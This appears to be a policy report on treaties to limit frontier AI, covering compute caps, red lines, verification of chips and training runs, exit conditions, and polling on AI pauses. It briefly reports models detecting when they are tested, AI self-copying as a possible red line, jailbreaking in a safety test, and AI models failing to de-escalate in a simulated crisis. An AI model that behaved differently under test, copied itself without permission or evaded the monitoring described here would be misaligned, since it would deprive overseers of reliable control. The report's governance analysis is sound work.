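| What it limits | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI of any size | Large models that look dangerous | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research on more capable general models | One use or ability |
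| When the limit applies | From the start | When audits find too much risk | From the start | When someone crosses the line |
| Who enforces it | Each state; later an international agency | Testing institutes and auditors | A US-China council, a technical body and, as a last resort, any member | Each state, unless parties create inspectors |
| How it ends | The agency finds that advanced AI can be built safely | A model that passes can go ahead | When researchers and governments have solved the main safety problems, possibly after decades | It need not end |

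A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would be strict. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about three times that much compute. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

If most frontier models turn out to be safe, the conditional treaty would restrict developers much less than a compute cap, because they would have to stop only when a model failed a test. But it depends on tests, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A dangerous model must also be at least partly trained before it can fail a test, and somebody may have copied it by then. A compute cap avoids that problem but would also ban many harmless models.

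#### Red lines

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed five red lines, and Dario Amodei has suggested starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from making these weapons by any means. A new agreement would therefore matter mainly for its requirements on developers, such as testing whether their models can help make such weapons and blocking users who seem to want that help.

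Governments would probably find this red line the easiest limit to agree to, but compliance would be hard to check because anyone who asks a model for help could cross the line. A compute cap, by contrast, applies to fairly few data centres. Scher and colleagues note that many companies already look for users trying to make biological weapons, but say it is unclear how thoroughly. Companies cannot monitor the use of open-weight models this way once users have downloaded them.

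A red line could also forbid AI systems from having a particular ability, such as copying themselves without permission. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that such a ban would target the danger itself and so might never need lifting. But nobody has a definition of these abilities that would hold up against a developer determined to pass the test.

Governments have banned a specific technology early before, in a 1995 protocol that forbids laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol as a precedent, but they think a ban on superintelligence has to cover much more, because a developer could create a superintelligence by accident while trying to build something else.

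### Who could stop a violator

In Miotti's draft, each state polices its own territory and reports suspicious projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. The parties promise only to negotiate an inspection agency later.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its initial members. A technical body would track chips, review training runs and keep a list of approved training methods. Any run above 10²² FLOP would first need written approval from both an American and a Chinese on-site inspector.

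A member that suspected a secret data centre could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a host no right to refuse one. The two countries most able to build superintelligence would therefore be the hardest to inspect against their will. However, neither would be likely to sign without this protection, and a refusal would at least make the other side more suspicious.

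If a state or company broke the rules, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project's computers or use military force to destroy its chips. The others would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as an act of aggression. A nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own data centres, so the threat is more believable against small countries than against the two that matter most.

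### Agreeing on the exit at the start

Supporters of a limit on AI mostly expect to lift it one day, because they want the benefits of advanced AI once it is safe. Finke looked at earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement. None set out criteria for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit rules mainly cover states that want to leave early.

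Negotiators have reason to settle the conditions for leaving a treaty or ending its limits before anyone signs. Governments' views of AI may change quickly, and a government that sees no legal way out is more likely to refuse to join or to cheat later. The conditions are also harder to negotiate once a limit is in force, because some companies and governments will gain from keeping it and others from ending it, and both groups will try to shape the conditions to suit themselves.

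Finke graded several possible conditions for relaxing a limit. The grades are one researcher's judgement, but they show why no single condition is good enough.

| Condition | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| Safety research and society's preparations have progressed | High | Medium | Medium |
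| AI has caused no incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Governments have created a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low |

Progress on safety reflects the risk best, but it is hard to turn into a rule. Suppose a treaty lifts its limit once a capable model resists attempts to make it produce harmful answers. In one test that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours in total and none got harmful answers on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days, so a treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted its limit too early.

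Finke recommends a five-year limit and a new organisation that would propose the conditions during that time. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. An extension seems to need everyone's agreement, so a government that wanted the limit to end could reject every proposal and wait for the limit to expire.

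States could leave earlier on four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as a country outside the treaty starting to catch up. Finke chose four months because that was the shortest time anyone had taken to build a frontier data centre. Miotti's draft allows six months. Scher and colleagues set no date for lifting the limit. They suggest waiting for several years of successful safety research, wide expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

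### How many chips a banned training run needs

The draft by Scher and colleagues uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its standard unit. On their assumptions, including that chips are busy half the time, one H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations (FLOP) per second. The length of a run in seconds is its total FLOP divided by the product of 10¹⁵ and the number of chips. With 1,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about a million seconds, or 12 days.

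Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. Doubling that to allow for cooling and other equipment gives roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The last column shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find a site of each size.

| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Could others find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | 200 years | Very difficult |
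| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 1 day | 4 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days | Yes, it is hard to hide |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed limit, needs a site large enough to detect from its buildings and power supply, unless the developer spreads the run over years. A run at the limit needs only the 1,000-chip site, which uses about as much electricity as a thousand American homes and would be easy to miss from outside. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same run would now be even harder to detect.

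Inspectors inside a declared site of that size would have much more evidence. They could see the chips drawing close to full power for 12 days and exchanging large amounts of data, which is typical of training, and they could ask for the operator's records. Checking compliance with a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP therefore depends on registers and inspectors, while satellites are useful mainly for the largest sites.

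### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes *C* FLOP to train today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60.

If a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten times the proposed limit, a developer could train an equally capable one within the limit after about two years at the low estimate of algorithmic progress, or in less than seven months at the high estimate. Miotti proposed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 2023, and Scher and colleagues chose the same number in 2025. Even at the low estimate, a training run of that size in 2025 could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much compute in 2023.

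Inspectors have the same problem with hardware. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. If progress were threefold each year, that limit would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three to offer the same protection. Inspectors would then be close to having to monitor people's home computers, which the researchers doubt would be feasible and consider morally undesirable.

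A limit on training also does not cover improvements made afterwards. Current "reasoning" models give better answers when they run for longer, so a developer can improve results without training a larger model.

Miotti proposes reviewing the limit at least once a year and lowering it as algorithms improve. Governments would have to keep agreeing to stricter rules, and each reduction would ban models that had been legal the year before. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change the limit immediately in an emergency, for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. They would also restrict research that improves algorithms.

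### Five layers of checking

No single method can show that a country is complying with such an agreement, so the drafts combine several. The readiness ratings below are overall judgements based on the evidence in this section.

| Layer | What it can detect | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Undeclared clusters and missing new chips | Ready for large sites and new chips | Small, smuggled or military stocks |
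| Inspecting data centres | Hidden equipment, tampering and chips that should be off | Mostly ready | Access to sensitive sites |
| Confirming computations | Banned training on declared chips | Prototypes | Unproven against a determined state |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Ready | Needs people who know and will talk |
| National intelligence | Large secret sites, suspicious purchases and hiring | In use | Small projects |

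#### Counting and locating chips

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Each country would also give the technical body a register of the chips, update it every 90 days, and report any transfer two weeks in advance. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

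New chips are the easier ones to track because a few companies dominate their supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. China's own supply chain is still developing. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre.

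Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Governments can use sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with technicians, but smuggled chips may have no records. An honest country can still fail to convince its rivals, particularly if it won't let them into military sites.

#### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could live near the largest sites, as they do at American nuclear power plants, and use sealed cameras and meters for power, heat and network traffic. They would confirm that the registered chips were there and that nobody had added others.

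If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This is the most dependable method available today, but it is very expensive because the owner loses all the income the chips could have generated.

#### Confirming a computation without seeing its secrets

The aim is to check that a data centre is running an existing model for customers, not training a new one, without learning the customers' questions or the model's weights. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a model does, so slow cables would still allow the data centre to run a model but would effectively prevent training, at least with 2025 methods.

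In another method, the operator declares what its chips did, and inspectors repeat some of the work to see whether the results match. They could do this on site and take no data away. Software could also review the training code and report only whether the code broke a rule.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) built a prototype for proving which data a developer used to train a model. In their experiments, it caught every attack described in earlier research on such proofs. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) says these methods need more work before inspectors can use them.

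Some checks could also be built into the chips, which could, for example, stop working unless they reported their location. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that features secure enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress, so they thought it would still take two to five years from then. Building new chips with these features or refitting old ones would take additional time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a "Compute Pause Button", which could include hardware that needs authorisation to run above a set limit.

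Barnett thinks chip monitoring must get beyond prototypes and demonstrations before governments can rely on it. A laboratory test shows that a method can work when everyone cooperates or when the researchers choose the attacks. Under a treaty, the method would have to work against a state with its own engineers, physical control of the chips and a strong reason to cheat.

#### Interviews and whistleblowers

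Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Inspectors could interview many of them, and a government would find it hard to recruit a large group for a secret project without anyone noticing.

Whistleblowers could report through secure channels and receive asylum for themselves and their families. Scher suggests rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A government might see such rewards as bribing its citizens to betray it.

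These methods need no new technology, but they could become less effective. If AI systems do most of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so there will be fewer witnesses.

#### National intelligence

The United States and China would each keep using satellites, intercepted communications and financial records to check on the other. Both would promise not to interfere with this monitoring, as in the US-Soviet arms treaties. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both countries, so neither would have to rely on an international agency's conclusions.

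Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are less confident about smaller ones or those inside military bases. A service may also know about a violation but be unwilling to reveal how it found out, which makes it harder to persuade other governments to act.

### Checking research as well as chips

Restrictions on research are the hardest part of the draft to verify. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

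Researchers usually need many more chips to learn whether a promising idea also works in a large model, so inspectors who miss the early research can still block its use at that stage. If they review the code for every large training run and allow only known methods, a secret team might discover a new method but couldn't use it on the biggest computers.

Scher lists 28 ways of checking or supporting a ban on research. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for watching known laboratories, five for checking how declared chips are used, and three for stopping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. The most promising are whistleblowers and intelligence for finding secret projects, and automated review of code and model use for watching known laboratories. Some of the others are weak. Lie detectors, for example, have no established record as a screening tool.

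Scher guesses that a legal ban alone would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most researchers and investors obey the law, but he calls the figure speculative. Secret data centres remain the biggest problem, especially if AI systems learn to do the research before governments reach an agreement, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts.

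The same tools could help a government spy on researchers or suppress work it disliked. Scher acknowledges this and considers whistleblower channels much safer than most alternatives.

### The shrinking ability to restrain AI

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so some years from now. He identifies 15 developments that could prevent them and judges how easily each could be reversed. He considers four reversible, including a refusal to accept international inspection and the political influence of AI companies. He considers six difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places nobody is tracking.

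The other five are almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new ways of building AI, and the creation, release or independent operation of a catastrophically dangerous model. A government can't make people forget a method or prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte.

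Barnett recommends fairly cheap steps that would keep open the option of limiting frontier AI. Governments would track chips, encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying it, pay for research on monitoring, and require developers to report what their models can do. The United States and China could also tell each other where their main data centres are. Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their full agreement in stages, because they accept that governments don't yet want it.

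Barnett recommends export controls to keep chip-making in a few countries, which would help inspectors. But these controls could make an agreement harder to reach, because China already sees them as an attempt to hold it back.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. This uncertainty is a reason to act early, but it would have been an equally good reason five years ago and will be in five years, so governments can't use it to judge how urgent the matter is. Barnett and Scher also helped write the draft agreement, so their papers are better read as further work on the same plan than as independent support for it.

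### Objections to strict limits

The draft by Scher and colleagues would concentrate power in two governments, which could veto training runs anywhere and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that this could help an authoritarian state. They reply that the present course is worse, because the first superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They also propose limiting the inspectors' authority and making its use more transparent. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but someone who thinks it is decades away or impossible would see the treaty as creating surveillance powers to prevent a dictatorship that isn't a real threat.

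A long halt would also delay any benefits of more capable AI, in medicine for example. Scher and colleagues answer that people could keep using today's models and that researchers could keep developing specialised systems, such as self-driving cars and tools for finding drugs. This would save some of the benefits, but how many depends on whether the technical body can separate specialised research from general research and whether the largest benefits need general systems. Scher and colleagues would rather lose some benefits than accept even a 10% chance of human extinction, but that number comes from experts who disagree widely.

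Some governments will object that a treaty freezes the current ranking of states, although they disagree about who would lose. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American lead as a drawback of their plan, while China fears that a slowdown would lock that lead in. Only members of the agreement could buy AI chips, which is meant to persuade other countries to join, and the council could admit more countries. Miotti's draft promises to share the benefits of safe AI around the world, but only in a single sentence without details, and many developing countries would probably want much more.

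Companies and armed forces will object to the inspections. Under the draft, inspectors would see training code and data but could not take storage devices out of the building, and sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Rivals would most expect to find a secret project at a military site, so each exception makes the agreement easier to accept but less able to reassure them. Better technology for checking computations would ease this conflict, and by making monitoring cheaper it could also help an agreement last longer, as in Gan's model. Until that technology is ready, Scher and colleagues see only two dependable options, keeping inspectors on site or keeping the chips switched off.

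## Opinion surveys, experiments and simulation exercises

The draft treaties need government support, and elected governments pay some attention to what voters want. Since 2025, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether companies should slow down or stop developing the most powerful AI. Finke notes that there is little data for most countries, though support for limits also looks plausible in Britain. Most of the evidence is about what Americans want their own companies and government to do, though polls on a joint halt with China would be more useful for judging support for a treaty.

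### American polls on slowing or stopping AI

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in late September and early October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, commissioned the survey. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best people at almost every mental task. It mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. People who knew more about what AI can already do were more likely to support strong rules, while those who worked in AI or used it daily were more open to unrestricted development.

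Pollsters asked similar questions in September 2026, when researchers' warnings and the summer's incidents were in the news. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a Data for Progress poll on a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey that Public First, a London firm, ran for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered people four options for the pace of AI development. The table also includes the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey from June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

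| Date | Poll | American sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Oct 2025 | Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | Superhuman AI | 64% say never build it, or only once it is confirmed safe; 30% say never |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Build no AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | The same voters | Coordinate with allies on AI standards | 55% support, 26% oppose |
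| September 2026 | Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| September 2026 | Public First, in The Blaze | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development or continue it | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

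Only one of these proposals involves other countries, and it has the second-lowest support in the table. It is about shared standards among allies, which is very different from a treaty with China.

Americans seem to prefer slowing AI development to stopping it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which drew on its own September poll. Over half of voters nonetheless opposed companies building superintelligence in another Bryson Gillette study, reported by Mousicos (2026) in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

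More people support oversight than support a halt. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 American adults for RAND, a research organisation, and also found very strong support for monitoring the most powerful systems (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*).

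### How wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters in two ways about a temporary ban that would stop companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

In one question, respondents preferred the ban by 63% to 17% over having no regulation and holding users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. In the other, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The standards included guardrails against helping to make biological weapons and against AI evading human control.

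Support for a ban therefore differed by 42 points depending on the alternative offered, so supporters and opponents of a moratorium could both quote this survey accurately. The institute thinks the 63% were mostly rejecting unregulated AI rather than calling for prohibition, which seems right.

Similarly, a ban on local data centres had 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative came with guardrails.

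Wording may also explain why Data for Progress found 68% support for a pause while Public First found 48% about a week later, since public opinion probably hadn't changed that much in that time. Data for Progress asked likely voters about a specific bill, whereas Public First asked adults in general whether to pause or continue, and many said they didn't know.

Asking about each policy separately can inflate support too. Among the AI workers in Bryson Gillette's survey, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development. Support for heavy regulation was therefore at least 52%, so some workers must have supported both, although a government negotiating a treaty would have to choose between them.

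### Safety, leadership and trust in China

When pollsters make Americans choose between AI safety and competition with China, most choose safety. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead as a result.

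Many Americans still care about that lead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider it extremely or very important (54% to 34%).

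Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, while 12% thought the United States was. Negotiators usually assume the United States is ahead. American voters who believe China is ahead might welcome an agreement that stops both countries, or they might think it would lock in a Chinese lead. A president seeking approval for a treaty would have to deal with that belief even if it was wrong.

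Trust is a bigger problem for a treaty than for a national pause. In a poll from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China, in which respondents trusted their own government most and the other country's least.

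Li also found that people who supported international cooperation, or thought AI benefited society, trusted a wider range of actors, including the rival. He suggests emphasising shared benefits could help, but people who already trust others may simply be more likely to support cooperation.

An American who wants a pause could still reject a treaty that relied on China's promise to comply. The inspection game suggests that distrust matters less when cheating is likely to be detected, but voters might not agree. Pollsters could usefully ask the same people about a treaty with and without inspectors.

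### An experiment in seven countries

The best source of evidence from China and the Global South is Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of imaginary proposals with randomly varied features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. The proposals favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and operated at either national or international level. Respondents compared proposals for AI in workplaces, policing and war.

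Overall, people preferred safety, government control and international rules. A proposal that favoured safety was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that favoured innovation. The difference was about three points for each of the other two features, though the preference for international rules was stronger for military AI.

| Country | Safety or innovation | National or international rules |
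|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | International |
| China | No clear preference | National |
| Germany | Safety | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | International |
| United States | Safety | No clear preference |

The two countries whose agreement matters most for a limit on frontier AI were thus the only two where people did not prefer international rules, though this does not mean that they opposed such rules. Across the seven countries combined, people rated even the less popular features above the midpoint of the scale on average.

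Support for regulating AI was among the highest in China, but this result is hard to interpret because people there may be cautious about what they tell a pollster. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, attributes the quiet public debate in China to "control, not consent". But Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while their government calls for UN-centred ones, so they were not just repeating its diplomatic position.

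The results from Brazil, India and South Africa suggest that people outside the main AI powers want a say in the rules. They provide less evidence about support for a treaty on superintelligence, since a person could want international rules for police cameras or military drones without wanting a cap on training runs.

### Would better terms win more support?

Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary whether a rival joined the agreement, how inspectors would check compliance, what happened to violators or how much the agreement would cost. These are the terms that governments would argue about most.

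A conjoint experiment on global climate agreements provides an analogy. The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve ran it in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States and published it in 2013. The imaginary agreements differed in their cost to households, how countries shared that cost, how many countries took part, who monitored them and how large the penalties were.

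People preferred climate agreements that cost less, shared costs in ways they considered fair and included more countries. A small penalty for countries that missed their targets also increased support. Overall support for climate action differed among the four countries, but people in all of them responded similarly to changes in an agreement's terms.

If opinion on AI works the same way, Americans would like a limit better if China joined it, and moderate penalties would make it more popular. The analogy with climate is weakest on cheating, because a country that secretly burns more coal makes everyone's problem slightly worse, while one that secretly builds more capable AI might win the race. People might therefore care much more about inspection in an AI treaty than in a climate one, and more about whether one particular country joined than about how many did. It would also be harder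 to show them the cost of a limit, because nobody can put a price on the medicines that a more capable AI model might have helped discover.

Researchers have also tested whether arguments change people's minds. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early American experiment with messages about an AI arms race. Most had little effect, but one reduced agreement with investing more in military AI by 27%. America's New Majority Project found an effect in the opposite direction. After people considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share who wanted America to develop it as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%.

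Both studies predate the incidents of 2026, so their numbers may be out of date. They still suggest that support for a treaty could change during a campaign over it, especially if opponents focused on China.

### Agreement is not the same as priority

People can agree with a policy without caring much about it. In a Fox News poll from May 2026, 40% of voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

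These figures are high, but the question was only about AI. Someone could call AI regulation very urgent and still vote based on food prices. To measure how much priority people give AI, pollsters would have to ask them to compare it with the economy, health care and other issues, or ask which candidates they would reject because of the candidates' positions on AI.

The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. This is a prediction about politics in general, so it doesn't show that AI would change how these people vote. Voters might care less about a treaty than about domestic rules, since a treaty's effects are more distant and it depends on other governments.

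### What experts see as the obstacles

In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues asked people who work on AI and its governance what makes cooperation difficult. Their 2025–26 project at the Geneva Graduate Institute focused mainly on four relatively advanced Latin American countries (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Uruguay) and compared them with African Union members. The African Union is developing a continent-wide AI framework, whereas Latin America has no regional framework.

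The researchers interviewed experts and surveyed 17 people, including diplomats, policymakers, academics, technical experts and people from companies and civil society. When asked what most limited their ability to prepare for AI risks, respondents most often chose a lack of political priority, closely followed by a lack of legal authority and funding problems. Conflicting interests, especially between companies and governments, came up in 67% of the answers about barriers to cooperation. Other obstacles included the speed of AI development, power struggles and a lack of technical knowledge.

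The experts thought the most feasible areas for cooperation were capacity-building, incident reporting and a shared way of classifying risks. They thought sharing details of advanced models and access to compute was the least feasible. This fits what governments have agreed to so far, and it suggests that a treaty requiring inspectors to see how developers train their models would be hard to agree.

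They also worried more about military uses of AI than about loss of control, which they ranked as the least severe of seven risks. Even so, 59% rated its potential impact as high or very high. Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were similarly more concerned, by 52% to 33%, about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so on their own. A ban on a dangerous use may therefore be easier to explain to the public than a cap designed mainly to prevent loss of control.

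#### Latin America and Africa

The percentages for Latin America are all multiples of one-ninth, which suggests that about nine people answered. About 78% of them thought the lack of a regional framework was a constraint. They were split over who should lead regional cooperation, mostly between the UN's economic commission for the region and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. In interviews, experts also mentioned political instability, ideological disputes, scarce resources and the influence of American and Chinese companies. One thought that having no strong framework allowed useful flexibility.

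The study has even less evidence from Africa. Some experts could not be reached or did not reply, and others cancelled at the last minute. Women and people from companies were also underrepresented. The study can show which obstacles experts mention, but it is far too small to measure how common these views are among experts in either region.

#### Expectations of an agreement

Ebner and colleagues also asked the Latin American respondents how likely the region was to achieve meaningful convergence on AI standards within two to three years. About 56%, probably five people, answered 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. They mainly blamed political disagreements and coordination problems.

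This question was about standards in one region, not a worldwide treaty. Standards are usually easier to agree on than binding limits, so these experts would presumably be at least as pessimistic about a treaty on frontier AI. Even a larger survey would need to specify which countries must ratify the treaty and what it must limit.

### Simulated AI races

In a simulation exercise, participants make decisions and deal with the consequences over a few hours. The best-known example for AI is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. Over several rounds, the teams direct research, negotiate and respond to one another's moves, while facilitators decide the outcomes.

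A 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and their co-authors described what facilitators learned from 43 games over four years. Races between the teams tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity was important because a team could lose its lead if a rival stole its technology. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

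The games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between teams that had strong incentives to compete. This resembles the assurance game, but the players had an advantage over governments because they could talk to everyone involved in the same room and didn't have to persuade a parliament or an army afterwards.

The 43 games are not independent tests of what governments would do, because the designers decided which technologies were dangerous and how fast they could advance. The findings also rely on facilitators' observations, and people who choose to play such a game may be unusually interested in AI risk. The results are most useful for spotting problems, such as an agreement with no plan for what happens after a theft, and can't be used to estimate how likely a real agreement is.

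The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 similar exercises when writing *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about a race between American and Chinese developers. In one ending the race continues, and in the other the leading American developer slows down. The project used the exercises to make the scenario more realistic, so the endings do not show how often players cooperated.

An expert interviewed by Ebner and colleagues described a more recent exercise in which AI models, including Claude and ChatGPT, took part in a simulated nuclear crisis. The expert said that none of the models chose to de-escalate in any scenario. The result could be a warning for governments that plan to use AI advisers, but it is not evidence of how human leaders would behave.

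### How public opinion could influence governments

Public opinion can affect an AI agreement because politicians may support one to win votes or avoid one for fear of a backlash. Leaders who already want an agreement can also use favourable polls to persuade colleagues. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so support from a modest majority of the public may not be enough.

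The link between public opinion and policy has been weak so far in the United States. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, but the administration chose a voluntary scheme that month. Voters also favoured coordination with allies on standards. The administration opposed global standards but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

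One reason for the gap is probably that voters give the issue low priority. A company that could lose billions of dollars from a rule will lobby against it persistently, while most voters who support the rule will do nothing. Lundgren and Tallberg found another possible reason. People with high incomes, a lot of education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others did, and politicians and their advisers are more likely to come from this group.

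Public opinion has even less direct influence in China, where leaders do not face competitive national elections and the government controls public debate. Chinese leaders may still worry about unrest if AI causes serious harm or unemployment. But a poll showing that Chinese people wanted a treaty would put much less pressure on Xi than a similar American poll would put on a president seeking re-election.

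Leaders can also influence public opinion. If Trump and Xi announced a limit on frontier AI, some of their supporters might come to favour it because their leader did. Current polls would then underestimate the potential support for an agreement. They could also overestimate it, since people who like the idea of a pause have not yet heard a sustained campaign against it focused on inspections, lost benefits and possible Chinese cheating.
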